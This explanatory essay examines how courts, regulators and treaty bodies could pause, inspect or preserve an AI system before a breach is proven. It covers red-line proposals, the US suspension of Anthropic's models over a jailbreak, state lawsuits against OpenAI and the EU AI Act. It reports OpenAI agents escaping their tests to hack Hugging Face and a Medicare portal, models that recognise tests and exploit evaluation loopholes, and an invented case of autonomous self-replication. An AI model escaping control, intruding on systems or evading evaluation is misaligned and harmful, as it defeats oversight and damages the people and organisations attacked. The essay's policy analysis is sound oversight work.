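# Interim orders to pause, inspect or preserve an AI system before a breach is proven

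## What an interim order is and why AI breaches raise the question

An interim order is a binding, temporary order that a court, regulator or treaty body makes before it finally decides a dispute. It requires one side to do something, or to stop doing something, while evidence is still being gathered. Most legal systems have a version of it. English-speaking courts often call these orders interim or preliminary injunctions, and the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, calls them provisional measures.

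Legal systems have such orders because a correct final ruling can come too late to matter. Suppose an owner is about to demolish an old house, a neighbour claims a legal right to have it kept, and the trial will take a year. If the judge waits for the trial and then finds for the neighbour, the house will already be gone. Lawyers call this kind of harm irreparable because no later judgment or payment could undo it. So the judge halts the demolition until the case is decided. The drawback is that the judge has to act on a fraction of the evidence, and an owner who may turn out to be right has to pay for the delay.

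Limits on what AI systems may do raise the same problem of timing. An allegation that a system or its developer has crossed a limit will come well before anyone can prove it. The court, regulator or treaty organ deciding the case (the adjudicating body) may need months to reach a breach finding, meaning a final decision, after full evidence and argument, that the limit was crossed. The question is what the body may order in the meantime.

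AI is a harder case than the bulldozer, partly because a model can be copied. Training produces a file containing a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model. A court can order one company to delete the file, but if there are copies on machines that nobody has identified, the court doesn't know whom to order to delete them. The company under suspicion also holds much of the evidence.

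Developers and regulators also cannot count on catching the problem before release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The first sign of a breach may therefore come from a system that is already running. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI software, according to The Straits Times article *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

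### Red lines

A red line is an agreed limit on AI behaviour or use that nobody is to cross, such as a ban on systems copying themselves beyond their developer's control. A campaign by two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, did much to popularise the phrase. Their *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) appeared during the UN General Assembly that September. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The signatories want governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

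The campaign defines a red line as a prohibition on something too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Some of its examples concern what people do with AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what the systems themselves do. One would prohibit systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Another, the "termination principle", would prohibit systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them. Any order to stop a model depends on this second prohibition, because the order would have no effect if the model could not be shut down. The organisers offer these examples as illustrations and leave the exact definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

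Those talks are far from finished. At the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law held in London in December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in closed sessions to work out which risks are unacceptable. The Future Society's summary of the sessions, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, lists seven domains, from chemical and biological weapons to loss of control, which covers systems that try to copy themselves or avoid being shut down. The specific prohibitions in the summary had "notable support" but not full consensus. Many participants also warned that red lines could be purely symbolic without technical means of verifying that developers respect them.

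A rule's wording determines what an accuser has to prove. The example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* prohibits a capability, so a successful laboratory demonstration would prove a breach even if no copy of the system ever left the building. Participants in London discussed denying advanced models direct access to the hardware that hosts them and to large cloud-computing services. Under a rule like that, an open cloud account might be enough to prove a breach. A rule against the act of escaping requires evidence of copies on outside machines. That evidence is the hardest to get quickly, and escape is the breach for which speed matters most.

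### No international body to rule on a breach

As of late November 2026, no international body has the authority to rule that an AI system has crossed a red line. The closest thing to a proposal for one is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 political leaders signed in September and the President of the Republic of Finland published. The signatories ask UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Convening states is much less than judging them, and the text does not mention a power to issue orders. The text is also not binding, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

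The absence of the first two is the larger obstacle, since the leading developers are mostly American or Chinese. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The United States and 85 other countries signed the summit's statement, but it contained no concrete commitment to regulate. On 23 November, at a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* described the closing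 text as a political appeal and found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. The campaign's deadline for a full agreement falls five weeks after that summit, and states that have only now heard a call to begin discussions will not meet it.

Talks on autonomous weapons give an idea of how fast diplomacy usually moves. The campaign includes a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control among its examples of a red line, and states have discussed such weapons for well over a decade. Two days before Bridgetown, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to keep talking until 2028, without committing to binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* points to one cause, which is that the convention governing the talks requires consensus, so any single country can block a deal.

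The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* outlines enforcement at several levels: a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems and punish violations, and an international technical body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that verifies compliance. This provides for routine inspections, and for penalties once a violation has been established. It does not cover the days or weeks after a serious allegation is made but before anyone has confirmed or refuted it, which is when interim orders would apply.

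### Two errors

The most drastic interim order is a halt, an order to stop training, running or offering a model. An adjudicating body with this power can make two kinds of error. A mistaken halt stops a model when no breach has occurred, so the developer loses revenue and time, and people who rely on the model lose access to it. A late halt comes only after a real breach has done lasting damage. In the extreme case, the damage is complete while the inquiry is still running, and the body never orders a halt.

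Bengio and colleagues describe a wider version of this choice, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. This dilemma concerns general policy, however, and an interim order differs from a law because it expires. A mistaken halt can end as soon as the evidence clears the developer, whereas a bad statute can remain in force for decades. Acting early is therefore less risky with an interim order than with legislation, but it can still do lasting harm, because a developer that stops for a month while its rivals continue may never catch up.

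Several participants in the London sessions worried more about waiting. They argued that industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" before anyone acts could mean that some harms from psychological manipulation by AI are never addressed. On loss of control, The Future Society records a concern that the window for intervening could close quickly once a system can deceive its operators or secure its own survival. These are opinions from an off-the-record workshop, and nobody there had measured how fast the window closes. The sessions also gave a reason for caution, since current monitoring tools may miss a violation when a model behaves differently under test than in the background. An adjudicating body may therefore have to decide with poor evidence both for and against the developer.

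For any given amount of evidence, if the body demands more proof before ordering a halt, it will stop fewer innocent developers but let more real breaches continue. Better evidence reduces both errors, but gathering it takes time, and the breach can keep spreading in the meantime. It therefore matters a great deal whether the body can order something short of a halt.

### Three kinds of measure

The mildest measure is a preservation order, which requires someone to keep evidence unaltered. For an AI developer, that evidence is mainly the weights, the checkpoints and the logs. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model at one point in its training. Checkpoints matter because developers keep changing their models, so an inspector who arrives in a month and sees only the current version may be looking at a model quite different from the one under suspicion. Logs are automatic records of what happened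 on a computer, such as who connected, which commands ran and how much data went where. Operators routinely delete old logs to save space, so evidence can be lost even when no one means to hide it. A preservation order requires the developer to store more data and stop deleting old files, but it does not slow a breach that is under way.

An access order goes further and lets inspectors see systems, records or sites. It can confirm or dispel a suspicion. It also carries greater risks, because a developer's systems hold commercial secrets and possibly state secrets, and inspectors cannot unlearn what they have seen. Such orders are likely to meet resistance. Participants in London expected companies to cite trade secrecy when resisting demands for transparency, and expected both governments and companies to invoke national security to get around red lines.

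A halt is the most intrusive of the measures and the only one that acts on the harm itself. An order to stop running the present version of a system cuts off its users at once, while an order to stop training a future version leaves them unaffected. How quickly a developer can comply depends partly on engineering, and governments have started to ask for the means to interrupt models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers including OpenAI and Anthropic committed to providing such mechanisms under a joint text that France announced on 9 November 2026. The French communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions. At Bridgetown, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, went further, saying that the ability to switch a system off should be a condition of buying it, according to the Berliner Zeitung.

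The natural course is to start with the mildest measure and move to stronger ones as evidence accumulates. Inspectors can examine the preserved logs, and what they find helps to show whether a halt is justified. This approach is sensible when a breach unfolds slowly, but when it unfolds quickly, taking the measures one at a time can make the halt come too late.

### An invented case

Suppose State A and State B have joined a treaty that forbids AI systems from copying themselves beyond their developer's control and sets up a body to hear complaints.

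On day 0, State A tells the treaty body that a model trained by a developer in State B has copied itself to outside servers, and asks for a halt. If the allegation is true, this may be autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. State A offers one cloud provider's traffic logs and a message from one insider as evidence, and State B denies everything.

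Traffic logs show which machine sent data to which address, when, and how much. They can establish that a very large file left the developer's network on a certain night. They usually cannot show whether a person or the model started the transfer, or what the file contained, because senders normally encrypt such transfers. Much the same trace could come from an engineer moving a backup, a customer's installation, or a safety team testing, with permission, whether the model can replicate. It could also come from a thief stealing the weights, which would be serious but different from the model starting the transfer itself.

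The insider claims that the model did this by itself, which the logs don't show. But this is one person's word, and nobody has questioned that person yet. If the insider wrote the message before hearing about the logs, it is an independent source that supports the same conclusion, but if the insider wrote it afterwards, it may be only one employee's interpretation of the same traffic.

The treaty body has seen none of the material that could settle the matter. The developer holds its internal logs and the checkpoints from the days around the transfer, all in State B, and whoever runs the outside servers can find out what is on them now. State B would have reason to deny the allegation whether or not it was true, and State A might gain from stopping a competitor if it has AI companies of its own.

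## Finding who can order a halt today

No international body can rule on a breach, so anyone who wants a model stopped has to turn to a national or regional authority. In the clearest example so far, the US Commerce Department issued an export restriction in June 2026 that led Anthropic to take two of its models offline for everyone. Florida has since asked a state court to limit OpenAI's development of new models, and California's governor has proposed an emergency shutdown power. The European Commission already has the power to restrict or recall models under the EU's AI Act.

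### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

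At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The government cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* describes the order as an export control rule that required Anthropic to get US permission before letting any foreign national use the models.

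CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) noted that the letter did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic still cut off everyone, Americans included, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking the people who logged in would not have been enough, because the restriction could also cover a foreign employee whose office software sent requests to Fable 5 in the background, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses. A narrowly worded order can therefore become a halt if the developer has no technical way to comply with it narrowly.

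The government feared that hostile actors would jailbreak Anthropic's models and misuse them, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Jailbreaking means getting round a model's safeguards, usually with specially worded requests. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government acted after learning of their report. Amazon and other companies had warned the Commerce Department that people could jailbreak the models and use them for nefarious purposes, according to earlier reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

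There is a reasonable case for acting on that fear. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. An official who learns, three days after release, that someone has bypassed them cannot immediately tell how serious the bypass is. If an attacker uses the model to find a flaw in a bank's systems, the attacker will still know about the flaw after the model is withdrawn. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the letter, the government had tried a milder measure first.

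Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one potential jailbreak, which was essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. The company argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop essentially all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

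Over the next two weeks, Anthropic compared the model with others more thoroughly. It reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even the older and less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, attackers could get elsewhere whatever the suspension kept from them. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results after the dispute had ended. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but this is weaker evidence because the center did not publish it.

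Anthropic's strongest point is that someone should have checked the report's findings against other models before the order. The company says it had already done this when it published its statement on 12 June, so the check need not take weeks. But the check covers only the jailbreak in the report. Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, and an official could reasonably worry that the Amazon researchers' method was a step towards one.

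Others criticised the legal basis and the lack of procedure. AFP's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported a wave of criticism within two days. Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, and Ghaffary and Eastland reported legal questions over whether export controls can regulate access to AI models at all. Export controls also fitted the danger poorly, because the letter did not forbid Americans from using the models, and an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. After the government relented, the analyst firm Constellation Research wrote in *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the main lesson was that the US had no set process for approving frontier models.

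On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the letter.

According to Ghaffary and Eastland, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address" security risks and had agreed to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models. Engadget, relying on the Financial Times, has "detect" instead of "deter". Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government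 earlier access to its most capable future models, rapid notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

The new classifier fixed the fault described in the Amazon report, but most of Anthropic's other promises went well beyond that fault. Anthropic presents them partly as a continuation of existing cooperation, and they may be good policy. But a company whose main product is offline has little bargaining power, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have endangered Anthropic's planned stock market listing. An official who can halt a model without stating reasons can also obtain concessions that have little to do with the reason for the halt.

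The dispute ended in negotiation, without a court ruling on the order. A legal challenge would have been difficult anyway. Commerce Department export rules are usually based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute American courts ordinarily use to review agency actions. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or exceeds the department's powers, but it cannot rely on the usual claim that the agency acted arbitrarily.

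The Commerce Department's order took effect the same day it reached Anthropic. But it governed who could use the models, and did not forbid Anthropic to train them or let American staff run them internally. In the invented case, where the alleged copies are already on outside servers, an order like this would cut off the developer's customers but leave the copies running.

### Asking a court in Florida or California

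A court offers more of the procedure that Anthropic wanted, but takes longer. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. On 28 September he filed a motion for a temporary injunction, Florida's name for an interim order. According to WPTV (2026), he wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models unless it has independent third-party safeguards and approval. He also wants the company to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and stop collecting data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. Other requests would stop OpenAI from marketing ChatGPT as safe, letting the chatbot speak in the first person, and prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

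Only the request about new models resembles a halt, while the others concern consumer protection. Even that halt would be conditional, because development could continue once an independent party had approved it.

Courts usually expect someone seeking an interim order to show irreparable harm. Uthmeier argues that Florida does not have to, because it is enforcing its police powers (its general authority to protect the public) through the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which expressly authorises injunctions. In such a case, he says, the state needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* describes the standard as a "clear legal right" to relief, which the state would establish by showing that it is likely to win.

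If the judge accepts this argument, Florida will not have to prove how quickly the harm could spread or whether anyone could undo it. It will instead have to show that OpenAI probably engaged in unfair or deceptive trade practices. That may be easier than proving that a model is about to escape, but a consumer-protection statute might offer little help against a company that is completely honest about a dangerous model.

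Much of Florida's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures about its agents and from public warnings by people at the company. The motion cites Altman's statement to the UN Security Council that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case for keeping them under human control. Uthmeier claims in the brief, quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, that the defendants have "publicly endorsed" the injunction. This claim is weak because a company can favour a rule that binds all its competitors and still oppose an order that binds only itself. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, drew that distinction in his reply, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. He also said that OpenAI had already paused training its most capable models. The company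 can end that pause when it chooses, whereas Florida wants an independent party to make that decision while the case runs.

A Florida court may also lack the power to stop development in other states. The provision that Uthmeier invokes allows injunctions "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that an order would have force beyond Florida's borders. The court can more easily protect children in Florida from ChatGPT than control training at a data centre in another state. Its power is therefore least certain over the request to stop development, which is the request that bears most directly on a red line.

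The case has also moved slowly, with most of the summer spent deciding which court should hear it. OpenAI transferred it to federal court on 2 July, arguing that one of the claims depended on federal law. Florida asked for it back on 10 July, and seven weeks later Judge Aileen Cannon still had not decided, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. She eventually sent it back to state court, finding that the defendants had clearly failed to meet the requirements for federal jurisdiction. The motion for an injunction was undecided when FOX 13 published *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, and no ruling appears to have followed by late November.

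California has also gone to court, but apparently without asking for an interim order. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) names an injunction in its title, but a complaint generally sets out what the plaintiff wants at the end of the case, and interim relief usually requires a separate motion like Florida's. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the relief sought as orders to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the public nuisance, penalties of $2,500 per violation, restitution and the surrender of profits, and does not describe any of it as interim. Bonta could still file a motion for an interim order.

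Even a prompt motion would have come too late to stop the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the complaint, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. In Florida's account, as summarised by WPTV, Hugging Face employees watched the attack and could not stop it even by destroying their own server clusters. California announced its investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued about four months after the attack. A suit like this can still change how OpenAI tests its next models.

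A court also depends on someone learning of the danger and bringing a case. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If California's numbers are right, an outsider would not have known about most of the incidents and could not have asked a judge to act on them.

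### California's proposed shutdown power

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, now wants state officials to be able to act without going to a judge first, a change from 2024, when he vetoed Senate Bill 1047. That bill would have required the largest developers to build a "kill switch", a means of shutting down their models. In 2025 he signed Senate Bill 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The law does not give the state control over shutting down models.

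After the attacks by AI agents became public, Newsom returned to the idea. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which he signed on 18 September 2026, told state agencies to submit recommendations by 16 November on subjects including a kill switch for frontier models, which an independent organisation would check regularly. The order did not allow anyone to halt a model. A kill switch is only a technical mechanism, and the state still needs legal authority to make a company use it.

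The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes the authority to order a halt. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced on 18 November that developers would need verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026), relaying the Anadolu news agency, adds that officials could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect at once, pending judicial review, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

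Under California's proposal, the company would have to persuade a judge while its model was offline, whereas in Florida the state has to persuade a judge while the company carries on. The developer would therefore bear the burden of delay, which is appropriate if the emergency is real. If it is not, how long the model stays offline would depend on how quickly a court hears the developer's challenge.

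The proposal includes several limits that were missing from the Anthropic episode. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, and withdraw a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed. After every order, the state's emergency services office would investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

The standard of evidence needs more precise wording before this becomes law. The word "compelling" comes from a news agency's account of the report. A bill that required only "credible" evidence would let officials act on much less, perhaps on the as yet uncorroborated account of one well-placed insider. In the invented case, the traffic logs and the insider's message might well be credible, but they are hard to call compelling while an ordinary backup could explain the same traffic.

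CalMatters reports that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain systems that go awry, a condition UA.News does not mention. If refusal is required, officials will have to ask the company to contain the system and wait for its answer. That is sensible for most incidents, since the developer knows its own systems best, but it works badly when a developer takes too long to reply, or promises to contain the system and then fails. A statute would therefore need to set a deadline after which silence or failure counted as refusal.

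Officials also have to hear about an incident in time to act. California currently gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the definition covers only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The report proposes widening the definition and cutting the deadline to 48 hours. That would be a large improvement, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted only about 60 hours. An incident notice sent at the deadline would have left officials about 12 hours to act, and only if OpenAI had noticed the attack when it began.

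The recommendations are not currently binding. California has no authority to order such shutdowns, and legislators cannot introduce bills until they return on 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged to see the report advance issues such as independent evaluation, which falls short of endorsing the shutdown power.

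Another Californian proposal, Initiative 25-0034, set numerical thresholds for an emergency. Alexander Oldham amended it in January under the state's initiative process, which lets citizens propose laws for voters to decide on directly. It would create a seven-member AI safety commission that could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026). Until the commission adopted its own definition, it would need "substantial evidence" that AI activity had directly caused, or was imminently likely to cause, harm above set levels. *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) sets these at ten deaths, 100 people in hospital, or infrastructure damage that cuts off essential services to more than 100,000 residents for over 24 hours. Compromising the state's election systems would also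 count. The initiative has not given California a power it can use, as the state still could not order a shutdown in November.

Numerical thresholds make a halt more predictable, but these would exclude many cases of autonomous replication. Under Oldham's text, a system operating outside human control qualifies only if it also poses an imminent risk of one of the other harms. A model that had copied itself to outside servers and was doing nothing else would probably not qualify, yet that may be the best time to intervene, while there are still few copies. A red line against escape makes the escape itself the breach, so a halt power meant to enforce it must apply before any deaths or blackouts occur.

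### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689, already provides for stopping a model. It puts the European Commission in charge of enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission's enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026. Articles 90 to 93 set out how it can move from a warning to a recall.

Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts may warn the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by sending a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. This threshold can be low because an alert lets the Commission use its other powers to examine the matter but does not itself stop anything. State A in the invented case could not issue an alert and would have to persuade the panel to do so.

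Under Article 91 the Commission can request documents and other information from the developer. It must explain the purpose and set a deadline, and it can fine a developer that supplies false or incomplete answers. The Commission could get the internal logs this way, but it would depend on the developer to find them and hand them over.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. This power resembles an access order. The article sets no deadline for finishing the evaluation.

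The power to halt is in Article 93, which lets the Commission request that a developer comply with certain duties under the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. Restriction, withdrawal or recall need only be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the Act therefore lets the Commission seek a recall before any evaluation is complete.

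A developer would contest that reading. It would be strange if the Commission needed an evaluation to ask for a new safeguard but not to take the whole model off the market. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, which is hard to show for a recall before anyone has examined the model. In favour of the literal reading, a recall power that had to wait for an evaluation would be useless in a fast emergency. But the article does not mention interim measures, so the Commission would be relying on an omission rather than an express power to act early.

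Even then, the effect might not be immediate. The Act gives developers a right to be heard, normally with at least ten working days to respond, though the Commission can shorten or skip this in urgent cases. Under Article 93, the Commission requests measures, and it can fine a developer that ignores a request up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is enough to make most companies comply, but the Commission cannot switch off the servers itself. The EU's courts can review the Commission's decisions, but bringing a case does not automatically suspend them.

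A recall can remove a model from the European market, but it is doubtful whether the Commission can recall an unreleased model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on experimental models that OpenAI was still testing. The same difficulty arises in the invented case if the developer has never offered its model in the EU. State A would then need help from the authorities in State B, where the developer is, and State B denies that anything happened.

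## Estimating how fast the breach is moving

Whichever authority hears the complaint has to estimate how long an order would still do some good. The estimate has three parts: how long the breach ran before anyone noticed, how long the news then took to reach the authority, and how fast the system is spreading. The authority can often date the first two from records, because both are over by the time the complaint arrives, but it has to forecast the third. The three are easy to confuse, but a breach that went unnoticed for months has not necessarily gone far, as two incidents caused by OpenAI's agents in 2026 show.

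### The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach

In its technical report on the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI dates the first confirmed leak of confidential data from the company's live systems to 04:38 UTC on 11 July. That afternoon the agents began running their own commands on one Hugging Face machine, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of linked computers. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The break-in therefore lasted about 58 hours. Fortune (2026) and Hugging Face's own timeline date the attack from 9 July, counting two days of activity before the agents got into the live systems.

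Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within about two days, when AI tools that sort its security alerts flagged it. Other AI agents then reconstructed the intrusion in hours from a log of more than 17,000 events, a job that usually takes days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When the company published the disclosure on 16 July, it had reported the attack to law enforcement but still did not know which model had carried it out. An authority that received a complaint that day could not have ordered a halt, because it would not have known who should receive the order.

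OpenAI found out about the breach partly by luck. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in an internal investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same kind of cybersecurity test, but the staff on call investigated and advised that the run did not need to stop. Better monitoring would not have saved any time that day, because the tool raised the alert and people misjudged it.

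The Medicare breach took much longer to come to light but hardly spread. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 September, 84 days after the first access, OpenAI emailed an inbox that the agency checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Staff read the message the next day and took the portal offline on 15 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until 19 September.

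Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept access.

The dates below come from OpenAI, Hugging Face, noze and Information Age, and days are counted from the agents' first access to the victim's systems.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
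|---|---|---|
| First access | 11 July (day 0) | 18 June (day 0) |
| Someone notices | Hugging Face, about 13 July (day 2) | OpenAI, by 12 August (day 55) |
| An authority hears of it | Law enforcement, by 16 July (day 5) | Services Australia, 10 September (day 84) |
| OpenAI knows its agents did it | 20 July (day 9) | By 12 August (day 55) |
| The victim closes the way in | About 13 July (day 2) | 15 September (day 89) |

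An authority that judged urgency by how long a breach went undisclosed would have treated the Medicare breach as the more urgent one. Nearly all of that delay came before anyone outside OpenAI could have complained, so a faster tribunal would not have helped, but a duty to report might have. In September OpenAI set targets of six business days for publishing incidents that are ready for disclosure and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", for which Tom's Hardware mentions only an initial notice "as soon as possible". Targets like these could not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI knew about the breach.

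Stopping the agents also took time, even though the developer was willing. OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on 19 July but did not stop all training and use of the main model involved until 25 July, and it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family on 29 July. Understanding what had happened took longer. Three outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. A full breach finding against a developer that contested the facts would presumably take much longer.

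### What each day of delay costs

Suppose a model is copying itself and the number of copies doubles every *d* days. A delay of *T* days then multiplies that number by 2^(T/d).

| Delay (*T*) | Doubling every day | Doubling every 7 days | Doubling every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| 5 days | 32 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 15 days | about 33,000 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 28 days | about 270 million | 16 | 1.9 |

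The seven-day column is an illustration, since nobody appears to have measured a doubling time for a model spreading in the real world. If that figure were right, the choice of forum would matter a good deal, because emergency arbitrators work to deadlines of days while the International Court of Justice usually takes weeks. Only an order within hours does much good if copies double every day, but the authority has time for a proper hearing if they double every month.

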